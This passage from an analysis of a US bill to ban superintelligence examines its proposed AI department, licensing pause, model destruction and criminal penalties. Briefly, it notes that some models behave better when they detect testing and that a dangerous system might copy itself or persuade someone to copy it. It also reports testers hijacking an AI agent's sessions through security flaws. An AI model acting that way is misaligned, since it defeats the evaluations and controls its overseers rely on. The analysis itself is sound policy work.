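Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, which would not become outdated in the same way. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over a large sample. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would agree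 not to go below a certain loss until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The limit would still apply if a more efficient training method reached that loss with less computation.

Kaplan welcomes the idea but says loss has drawbacks as a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful and possibly dangerous. A legal limit would also need an agreed sample of text, kept secret so that companies could not train on it.

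### Could the Department change the number?

An agency can't change a number that Congress wrote into a statute unless the statute gives it that power. Stan, Roll Call and Cappelletti do not mention any such power in the bill. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. In California, a state agency reviews the definitions every year from 2027 and sends the legislature its recommended changes.

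Even if the Department had that power, it could not use it for most of the pause, because it would still be hiring staff and writing its first rules. Only Congress could lower the threshold to account for better algorithms, or raise it to exempt models that turned out to be harmless.

### When the pause would end

The sponsors' documents and the press describe the end of the pause slightly differently. According to Stan, the Department must be "fully staffed" and have set clear rules. The September summary by Sanders and Casar said that the regulator had to be "up and running" and have procedures for reviewing models. Cappelletti mentions only the safety rules. "Fully staffed" is harder to meet than "up and running", because an agency can operate with half its posts empty, and a large one almost always has some vacancies as people leave. If Stan's wording reflects the statute, someone will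 have to decide how many vacancies the Department can have when the pause ends.

Congress has sometimes created departments quickly. President George W. Bush signed the law establishing the Department of Homeland Security on 25 November 2002. The department opened 60 days later and had taken over most of its 22 component agencies by 1 March 2003. But it inherited those agencies' employees, offices and rules. Even so, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programs in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list twenty years later.

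The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a closer comparison, because it had to hire many of its experts and write new rules for a large industry. President Barack Obama signed the law that created it on 21 July 2010, and it opened a year later. It issued its central mortgage rule, which requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay, in January 2013. The rule took effect in January 2014, three and a half years after Obama signed the law. The bureau was still expanding then and had added several hundred employees in the previous year or so.

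The bureau's speed was not unusual. The Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years to write on average, ranging from one year to almost 14. Agencies normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Companies can then challenge the rule in court, and the court can suspend it while hearing the case.

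The AI Department would have some advantages. It would face intense pressure to finish, and it could borrow from companies' published safety plans and Europe's rules. The Commerce Department also has a small group of specialists who test AI models. But the AI Department would be competing for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world, and it would have no existing federal safety rules for advanced AI to copy.

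Three years is a reasonable central estimate for the length of the pause, roughly midway between when the consumer bureau issued its mortgage rule and when the rule took effect. The pause might last only a year if Congress allowed temporary rules without the usual comments and transferred staff from other agencies. A long lawsuit or a fight over who runs the Department could extend it to five years or more. After three years of sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would require only about 5 × 10^23, a twentieth of the threshold. Even with threefold yearly gains, it would take less than 4 × 10^24.

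Using an existing department would be faster than creating a new regulator. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. The Energy Department already has national laboratories, supercomputers and people with security clearances. Sanders and Casar want an independent regulator that works only on AI, though one drawback is a longer pause.

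### What an unwilling administration could do

A president who signed the bill would presumably want the Department to work. The difficulty would arise if Congress overrode a veto, or if a new president took office during the pause, which is quite likely if it lasts three years.

The Trump administration opposes the idea of a pause. The day before Roll Call reported on the bill, Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". His officials have also objected in principle to creating new AI agencies. According to Forkast, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios co-hosted a meeting on 1 and 2 September at which the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against it.

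An administration that favored rapid AI development could refuse to nominate a secretary or hire staff, but that would prolong the pause and hurt the companies it wants to help. It could end the pause sooner by staffing the Department quickly and writing weak rules. The reported condition for ending the pause requires the rules to be clear, not strict. A rule that only required companies to submit a form and wait ten days would be clear. Unless the statute sets minimum standards, such an administration could end the pause within months.

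A president who wanted to stop AI altogether would, by contrast, have an incentive to leave senior posts empty, because doing so could make a temporary pause indefinite without asking Congress. Similar vacancies left the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, with too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022.

Congress could also prolong the pause. In 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would block anyone Obama nominated to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau unless Congress weakened the agency. The Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, three years after Congress created the bureau. Senators who wanted a longer pause could likewise block nominees for secretary of the AI Department, and either chamber could refuse to fund the department's hiring.

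A later administration could also cut the Department's staff after the pause had ended. In 2025, Trump's officials tried to dismiss nearly 90 percent of the consumer bureau's employees, which led to a long court fight. If the Department had to stay fully staffed to keep the pause from returning, cuts on that scale would bring it back. If the pause ended for good once the Department met the conditions, companies would still need charters, but the Department would have hardly anyone left to grant them.

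If the pause didn't end, a company subject to it could sue, because federal law lets courts order an agency to do something it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. The company would have a fairly strong case if the bill set a deadline for the rules and the Department missed it. None of the press accounts mentions a deadline, and without one judges tend to give agencies a lot of time. Judges also can't make a president nominate a secretary or make the Senate confirm one.

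## What would the Department of Artificial Intelligence do?

The Department would decide which companies may build advanced AI systems, follow each system from plan to release, and keep unsafe ones from the public. It would also enforce the ban, which includes supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. No federal agency has such powers over AI today. Accounts of the bill describe these duties in some detail, but none gives the Department's budget, staff size or list of offices.

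### The secretary and the Advisory Board

The Department would be the first new cabinet department since Homeland Security. The president would nominate its secretary, subject to Senate confirmation, and could dismiss the secretary for any reason.

The department could be small. If companies kept producing about two models a month above the threshold, as they did in 2024, it would have 24 to review each year. If each review took 20 people three months, or five person-years, the department would need 120 full-time reviewers. Inspectors, lawyers and investigators might bring the total to several hundred. The Department of Education, the smallest in the cabinet, had about 4,100 employees before the Trump administration's cuts in 2025. The main reason for cabinet rank would be to give the regulator equal standing with Commerce and Defense, which want AI to advance quickly.

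An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would give the Department independent scientific and technical advice. Sanders and Casar said in their September summary that its members would be AI experts, and Roll Call confirms that the introduced bill includes a board. Neither source describes who would appoint the members or what conflict-of-interest rules they would face.

General federal law would fill part of that gap. Advisory committees must normally have a balance of viewpoints and hold open meetings. Part-time government advisers commit a crime if they work on a matter in which they have a financial interest, but the official who appoints them can waive the rule when the government needs their expertise badly enough. That official would be tempted to grant waivers, because many of the people who best understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them.

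An advisory board also can't stop a decision it disagrees with. In November 2020, ten of the eleven outside experts advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, voted that the evidence did not show it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three of the experts resigned. The AI board would have more influence if the secretary had to publish a written explanation whenever the Department rejected its advice.

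### One company's path to approval

After the pause, a company that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would first need a charter. This is different from the corporate charter, usually granted by a state, that creates a company. The requirement covers selling as well as building, so it could include cloud providers that sell access to other companies' models.

The company would then submit a plan for the model. A useful plan would give the number of parameters and training tokens, the sources of the data, the tests the company intends to run and the results that would make it stop. It is unclear whether the Department could reject the plan. Roll Call reports that companies would have to "submit" plans and, separately, get final approval before public deployment. If submission is enough, the company could start training immediately, and the Department's main chance to object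 would come after the company had spent most of the money.

During training, the Department would monitor the system for dangerous capabilities. Developers regularly save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, which inspectors could test. Timing would be a problem because the whole run would take only 29 days on 50,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their capacity. If inspectors needed a week to test a checkpoint while training continued, the company would perform another 1.2 × 10^25 operations before the results were ready, which is more than the bill's threshold. Pausing the run for that week would leave the chips idle, at a rental cost of about $17 million.

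Testing an early checkpoint can also give false reassurance. A model fresh from pretraining may contain knowledge that it can use to complete long tasks only after reinforcement learning. Inspectors would need to do some of that training themselves. They would also need an exemption from the ban on possession, since a test might reveal that they were holding a prohibited system.

The company would then ask for final approval, and the result would depend heavily on what it had to prove. The accounts by Stan, Roll Call and Cappelletti don't give a standard of proof. Under general administrative law, a company seeking a license usually has to show that it qualifies, and a court can overturn a refusal that is arbitrary or lacks supporting evidence. Those rules don't specify how safe a model must be.

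The standard matters because it determines how much testing a company would need to do. If a model does something dangerous with probability *p* on each task, it has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of completing *n* independent tasks safely. That probability falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A company that wanted 95 percent confidence that its model failed less than once in a million tasks would need about three million tasks without a failure. It could run that many, which is an advantage over testing drugs on people. But the tasks would have to resemble real use, and some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better then.

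The accounts also report no deadline for a decision, so a review could last for years.

If Roll Call's wording matches the bill's text, the company would need final approval only for *public* deployment. It could use the finished model internally while it waited, provided the model had no precursor characteristic. In Cappelletti's version, advanced systems need approval before they can be "deployed", which might cover internal use too. AI companies use their best models to write code and do research long before releasing them to customers, so a review only before public release would miss an important period of risk.

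### Removing a dangerous capability

A system with a precursor characteristic is probably meant to become lawful again once the characteristic is removed under supervision, since supervising the removal would make little sense if the system remained illegal. But none of the published accounts describes a rule that protects a company while it removes the characteristic.

Federal rules on dangerous pathogens offer a precedent. A diagnostic laboratory that unexpectedly finds anthrax in a patient's sample does not break the law by having it, even if it isn't registered to keep anthrax. The laboratory must report the finding and transfer or destroy the sample, normally within seven days. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to test their models and report what they found. Most repairs to a model would take longer than seven days, so the company might have to secure the model and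 use it only for supervised work.

The repair itself is difficult. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which train a model to do badly on a chosen subject. Deeb and Roger tested several of them in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the others, which the models could not have worked out from the retraining. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the others, which suggests that most of the knowledge had still been in the parameters.

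A more reliable method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A company with a finished model would also have to retrain it from scratch, at roughly the original cost.

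Filtering suits the weapons trait best because much of the relevant knowledge comes from identifiable documents. Hacking and AI research draw on general skill at programming and reasoning, and no one knows how to remove the harmful part and leave the rest. For those traits, the Department might have to choose between accepting safeguards that block the capability without removing it and demanding a much weaker model.

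The department could at least test a repair by giving outside specialists the model's parameters and a fixed computing budget, and asking them to restore the capability. If they succeeded with little computing, the company would have hidden the capability without removing it.

### Destroying a superintelligence

Destroying a model means erasing every copy of its parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. The company would have copies on the servers that run the model, in backups and among its training checkpoints. If it had encrypted every copy, it could make them all unreadable by destroying the keys.

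Even after inspectors confirm that a particular drive is blank, another copy may exist elsewhere. To rule that out, they would need a record of every copy from the start of training, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of enriched uranium. The power to destroy therefore depends on monitoring before and during training.

Erasing the parameters would also leave behind the training data, the code and the people who know how to use them, so the company could build the system again. Smaller models trained on the system's answers might retain some of its abilities. An effective order would have to address all of these, and it is unclear whether the authority the bill grants to supervise destruction goes that far.

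Destroying a system would work best while it was still confined to a few secure computers. A system able to disempower humanity might also be able to copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to copy it. The Department would have to act before that happened, probably on incomplete evidence.

### What the government can do now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for federal testing of AI models. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has little regulatory power. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release.

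This arrangement has produced useful work. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers could take control of the agent's session about half the time by combining the flaws with another technique. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. CAISI could not have taken the product off the market if OpenAI had refused to fix them.

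Casar told reporters that relying on companies' voluntary commitments and their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. Several other proposals would keep the system largely voluntary. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

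Congress could also make CAISI more permanent without making it a licensing agency. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Obernolte's office, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would formally establish the center within Commerce. The draft also defines "independent verification organizations", which suggests a role for outside auditors. Relying on them would require fewer government experts than the Sanders and Casar bill, but companies might seek out lenient auditors.

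### Lessons from reactors and drugs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the closest precedent for supervising a system throughout its life. Under its traditional process, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to operate it. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors at each operating plant. Its legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which allows some risk.

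The NRC's reviews can take years. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, applied for certification of its first design at the end of 2016, and the commission issued the final certification in January 2023. The application was about 12,000 pages long and cost more than $500 million to prepare. Companies often replace AI models within months, so a six-year review would be far too slow. Even the 18-month limit that Trump ordered the NRC to set in 2025 for decisions on new reactors would be too long.

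The FDA is faster. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the agency its plan and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, the company must show that it is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The agency aims to finish a standard review about a year after receiving the application.

The FDA's history also shows why final approval should require an explicit decision. Until 1962, a drug application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its manufacturer for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress then changed the law to require the agency's approval. A sensible system for regulating AI could combine the two rules by letting training begin if the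 Department did not object to the plan within 30 days, but forbidding release until the Department approved it.

Developers update AI models constantly, unlike approved drugs, which stay the same. Congress dealt with a similar problem in medical devices in 2022, when it let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The AI Department could do the same for routine security fixes and require a new review for updates that made a model more capable.

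Critics of this kind of regulation argue that it suppresses innovation. A reader commenting on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a LessWrong post about an earlier proposal, pointed out that France built an impressive nuclear industry without the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But France had its own nuclear safety regulator from 1973, and a single state-owned utility built the same few designs repeatedly, which made each review easier. The comparison is therefore better evidence for standardizing applications than for abolishing licenses. It does support the critics' narrower point that a badly designed process can do a country great harm, and Sanders and Casar's bill, as reported, contains little to prevent that.

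### A department without a ban

Congress could create an AI department without banning anything. H.R. 9323, introduced on 15 June 2026, would establish a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists no cosponsors.

Policy Soup's *H.R. 9323 (119th) Legislative Design* shows that the bill went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which handles the organization of the federal government. A bill to license AI companies would normally also go to the Energy and Commerce Committee. H.R. 9323 therefore seems to be mainly about reorganizing the government, though its official title includes the catch-all phrase "and for other purposes". The words "advanced technology" also suggest a department with a wider remit than the one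 Sanders and Casar propose, and perhaps one that would promote technology as well as regulate it. Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with the NRC and another agency in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Some opponents of the ban also want an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a permanent ban but writes that the country "certainly" needs an agency, as he told the Senate in 2023.

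The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing regulators. Kratsios, quoted by Forkast, says policymakers need not treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". This approach works reasonably well for particular uses of AI, such as medical software, which the FDA already reviews. But no existing regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model in training, because it has no particular use yet.

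### Capture, expertise and political control

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Large AI companies could afford the lawyers and testing that a charter required, while a new competitor might not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a licensing agency at the same 2023 hearing where Marcus testified, and some critics suspected he wanted to keep rivals out. The compute threshold would spare most small companies, and Congress could lower fees for new ones, as it does for small drug companies. Neither measure would stop large companies from shaping the rules by lobbying and offering regulators future jobs.

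A shortage of experts makes regulatory capture more likely, because an agency that can't do its own checks has to trust the company. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software that the agency had not fully understood pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

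The AI Department would struggle to hire enough people on ordinary federal salaries, which mostly stop just below $200,000, because leading AI researchers can earn many times that. Congress lets several financial regulators pay more than the usual scale, and it could do the same for the Department. The Department would need only a few hundred specialists, and some might accept lower pay because they worry about the technology. Most of them would come from the companies they would be regulating, so the bill ought to limit how soon they could return.

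Political control may be harder to fix. A president could press the secretary to approve a friendly company's model quickly and delay a critic's application. Trump already takes a close interest in how agencies handle AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that he issued an executive order in September telling them to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though some still use the old term. He then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on the technology (*Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, Open Magazine, 2026). If the order applied to the new Department, its officials would have to use "superintelligence" for both the systems the Act prohibits and ordinary AI such as spam filters.

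Congress could instead create a commission like the NRC, whose five members serve staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from the same party. That structure offers less protection from presidential control than it used to. Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and that year the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

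Sanders and Casar could reply that elected officials ought to control decisions this important, and that a president who misuses the Department at least has to answer to voters, unlike the head of an AI company. That is a good argument for letting a president set the Department's general policy, but a weaker one for letting a president influence individual applications. Congress could discourage such influence by requiring the Department to publish its test results and its reasons for every decision, and by giving rejected applicants a quick appeal to the courts.

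## Who could be punished, and for what?

Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and prosecutors would have to prove only recklessness, not intent. The prison term could apply to both a chief executive who approves a forbidden training run and a student who keeps a forbidden model on a home computer. A company would face the corporate death penalty.

### What the crimes are

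The ban creates the widest set of crimes, because it covers possession and funding as well as development and deployment. The funding crime might apply to customers as well as investors, since a customer who pays $20 a month for a chatbot also helps to pay for its development. Reason's account of the text does not distinguish between the two groups.

During the pause, the crime would be developing an advanced AI system. Afterwards, it would presumably be building or selling one without a charter.

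Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced in September that the penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. No general federal law covers attempted crimes, so Congress has to mention attempts in each statute where it wants to punish them. A company that planned a run of 5 × 10^25 operations could be guilty of an attempt even if investigators arrived and it stopped after a day, far below the threshold. Prosecutors normally have to prove intent for an attempt, so recklessness would probably not be enough. A company could circumvent the pause by splitting one project between two subsidiaries, keeping each below 10^25 operations, and then merging their models.

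The announcement set the same 20-year maximum for all of this. The introduced bill may apply that maximum to only some violations, since Cappelletti reports that violations could bring up to 20 years "in some cases". Judges could also impose much shorter sentences.

The announcement mentions no fines. Courts could impose criminal fines anyway, because general federal law allows up to $250,000 for an individual's felony and $500,000 for a company's, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. An agency can seek civil fines without proving guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but only if Congress authorizes them.

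The federal government may be exempt. According to Reason, the bill says that no "person" may do what it forbids, and the Supreme Court ordinarily presumes that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. Unless the bill defines the word more broadly, the Defense Department could argue that it is allowed to build a superintelligence in its own laboratories. A contractor that built one for the department would still count as a "person" under the bill.

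### What recklessness means

Under the usual American definition, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A person is negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen, and acts with intent if they want the result.

Suppose a company finishes a model during the pause and finds that training took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the chief executive planned to pass the threshold and recorded the work as two smaller projects, that is intent. If engineers warned that reinforcement learning would probably push the total over the threshold, and the executive told them to carry on without checking, that is recklessness. If nobody noticed an arithmetic mistake that a careful company would have caught, that is negligence, and the company's staff would not have committed a crime under a recklessness standard.

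Recklessness would matter more for the ban, because a model's abilities are harder to predict than its training compute.

### An executive, an engineer and a student

The head of research at a chartered company might approve a training run after reading a safety team forecast that the finished model has a 30 percent chance of being able to break into computer networks. If the model turned out to have that ability, the case would depend on whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, since the executive knew about it. The usual definition sets no percentage, so jurors would have to weigh the odds against the possible harm and the reasons for going ahead. They would probably be more lenient if the company had tested every checkpoint and stopped at the first sign of trouble. The executive would have a much better defense if the Department had seen the same forecast and approved the plan,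 because courts sometimes excuse people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal.

An engineer who replaces failed chips on the same project may never see the forecast. To convict the engineer of helping the executive commit a crime, prosecutors would generally have to show that the engineer knew about the crime and meant to assist it. But "develop" could describe the engineer's own work, in which case recklessness would be enough for a conviction. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* described the prison terms as being for "the individuals in charge", but the announcement refers to "persons" and makes no exception for junior staff.

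Employees who test models for danger might be most at risk, because they would be the first to learn that a model had a banned trait. Any legal protection for companies that report and repair such models would need to cover these employees too.

Suppose a student downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters to summarize lecture notes. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 30 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer. If it can also break into computer networks, the student possesses a banned system. The student is not reckless if they have no idea the model can do this, but keeping the file after reading a news story about its hacking ability could be reckless.

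The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, and he said he didn't know it could. The court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew this, partly because many Americans own guns innocently and the crime carried up to ten years in prison. The bill would give the student less protection than Staples had, and its maximum sentence is twice as long.

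Prosecutors would probably not pursue thousands of students, but they might well pursue a website that hosts the file, such as Hugging Face. The website would also possess the model, and would probably learn of the danger sooner. The law that usually protects websites from liability for what their users post does not apply to federal crimes.

People who already had copies when the bill became law would need time to delete them. When the federal government banned bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, it gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in.

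### The corporate death penalty

The phrase has no fixed legal meaning. MeriTalk took it to mean forced dissolution, cancellation of the company's charter and a permanent end to its business, and Gizmodo described it similarly. Both were interpreting the September announcement, which mentions the penalty but not who would impose it or how.

If the government canceled a company's charter from the Department, the company could no longer build or sell advanced AI but could continue its other work. The company would cease to exist if the government canceled its corporate charter.

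States can revoke the corporate charters they grant. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. States often dissolve companies that stop filing paperwork or paying taxes, but they very rarely dissolve a large organization for breaking the law. New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association in 2020, alleging that its leaders had misused its money. A judge rejected the attempt to dissolve it in 2022 because the alleged misconduct had not caused the kind of public harm that would justify a "corporate death penalty".

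Congress probably can't order Delaware's officials to revoke a charter, because the Constitution prevents it from commandeering state governments. But Congress can let a federal court dissolve a company, as it did in the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, its main law against organized crime. That law requires the court to make "due provision for the rights of innocent persons".

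Banking law is a closer model. Since 1992, when a national bank is convicted of money laundering, its federal regulator has had to hold a hearing on whether to revoke its charter, which gives it the right to operate. The regulator considers whether senior managers knew about the crime and whether the bank cooperated. In practice, the government prefers to keep big banks open. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money. The bank and its parent company paid about $3 billion and accepted a limit on the bank's growth, but the bank kept its charter.

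A similar hearing would be important under the Sanders and Casar bill because a company can be guilty of a crime that its leaders opposed. Federal courts generally hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit on the job and at least partly for its benefit, even if the company told them not to. If the corporate death penalty were automatic, a crime by one reckless engineer could end a company with 5,000 employees.

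A wrongful dissolution would be almost impossible to undo. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm, which had started the year with about 28,000 American employees, gave up auditing public companies and collapsed. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had let the jury convict without enough proof of a guilty mind.

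Dissolving an AI company might also do less than the sponsors hope. Liquidators normally sell a company's property to pay its creditors, but the most valuable property might be a model that nobody could legally buy. The company's researchers could take their knowledge to a competitor. A court would also have to decide how to treat a laboratory owned by a larger company. For Google DeepMind, it could dissolve only the laboratory or also its parent, Alphabet, whose products include Gmail and YouTube. If courts dissolved only the subsidiary, a large company could give its riskiest work to one it was willing to lose.

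### Fines in other AI laws

Existing AI laws rely on fines. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows civil fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the U.S. Senate would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

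A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion in Europe. It would bring in enough revenue to cover a $1 million fine in about 13 minutes. Sanders and Casar are right that fines on the American scale would not stop such a company from building something it expected to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Prison and dissolution are too harsh for small violations, such as a late report or a poorly kept record. A regulator with no milder penalty would probably let most of these pass, and companies would learn to ignore the rules against them. Adding civil fines tied to revenue would give the Department a penalty it could use regularly. Prison could then be reserved for people who deliberately or recklessly built a dangerous system.

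### Is 20 years similar to the penalty for developing nuclear weapons?

The sponsors say the Act's maximum sentence is "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". It is similar to the penalty in one federal law, but not to that in the main one.

| Crime | Required state of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing a nuclear weapon (Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2272) | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
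| Taking part in or supporting a terrorist power's nuclear weapons program (18 U.S.C. 832) | Willfulness or knowledge | Up to 20 years |
| Possessing enriched uranium or running a reactor without permission (Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2272) | Willfulness | Up to 10 years |
| Breaking the ban or the pause under the bill | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The 20-year figure matches the penalty for helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism to get nuclear weapons. Under current law, a person who knowingly helps to develop a nuclear weapon in the United States faces at least 25 years. The bill would therefore punish building a superintelligence less severely than current law punishes building a nuclear weapon, which is odd if the sponsors consider superintelligence a threat to all of humanity.

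The bill punishes less serious conduct more harshly than nuclear law does. Gizmodo wrote that Sanders wanted superintelligence to be "as radioactive as enriched uranium". Under the Atomic Energy Act, possessing enriched uranium without permission ordinarily carries a maximum of ten years in prison, rising to life only if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. Prosecutors must also prove that the offender acted willfully, which usually means knowing the conduct was illegal. The closest nuclear equivalent to training a model without a charter is running a reactor without a license, and the bill would double that crime's ordinary maximum while requiring less proof of guilt.

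### Objections to the criminal penalties

Reason argues that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Federal law already bans some dangerous objects on the same basis. Anyone who knowingly possesses the smallpox virus without permission faces at least 25 years in prison, even if no one is harmed. Waiting for harm would make no sense when it could be an epidemic, and the sponsors can make the same argument about superintelligence. The comparison is weaker for precursor characteristics, because a laboratory can identify smallpox with a standard test, but evaluators may disagree about whether a model greatly accelerates research.

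Reason also objects that the criminal penalties reach reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The best reply is that penalties limited to intentional violations would hardly ever apply. An AI company usually wants a model that writes good code, and the ability to hack comes with it. Its leaders could truthfully say that they never wanted a dangerous model, even if they had expected one. Recklessness covers people who knowingly take that risk and excludes those who were unaware of it.

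This reply is persuasive for executives, but few people at a leading AI company could now claim to be unaware of the risk. Prosecutors could use the companies' admissions about hacking to argue that everyone working on the next model knew what it might do. A junior engineer facing 20 years in prison would then have to rely on the vague word "unjustifiable" for protection. Congress could instead set a lower maximum sentence for recklessness, as federal computer crime law does. Under that law, a first offense of damaging a computer during a break-in carries up to five years if the damage was reckless and up to ten if it was intentional.

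The most serious constitutional objection is vagueness. Under the Fifth Amendment, a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide that themselves. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. A defendant could argue that the bill requires a similar guess, because it defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence.

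The government's best answer also comes from *Johnson*, where the court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A jury in an AI case would hear evidence about a real model. The government could add that jurors need only decide whether the model had one of the six listed traits. That reading would make the bill clearer, but also much broader.

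Courts also tolerate some uncertainty in laws aimed at businesses, which can afford legal advice. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to restrain trade, which courts read as restraining it unreasonably, and the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the act in 1913. Prosecutors have made the law workable by bringing criminal cases mostly over clear misconduct such as price fixing. A court would probably uphold the AI ban as a whole and throw out individual prosecutions that relied on the most loosely defined traits, particularly deception. The Department could prevent many such cases by publishing tests for each trait and telling companies in advance whether a model passed.

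Developers of open-weight models might also claim that publishing a model is free speech. Federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer code, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But courts give code less protection when the government is regulating what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that decrypted DVDs. The claim is weaker for a model's parameters than for code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or explanation. The government would still have to show that the ban served an important purpose and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. It could probably do that for a model that helped people make biological weapons, but it would have more trouble with one whose only banned trait was an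 ability to bluff.

A researcher who published a paper about a faster way to train models would have a much stronger claim, even if "develop" were broad enough to cover the research. In 1979, the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The AI bill could avoid a similar dispute by exempting papers, lectures and other descriptions of research.

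## How does the bill differ from earlier attempts to prohibit superintelligence?

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and send people to prison for building it. Earlier American proposals did neither. Two were public appeals without legal force, and two were Senate bills that would have required safety testing or stopped data center construction. Walker calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

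### Two public appeals

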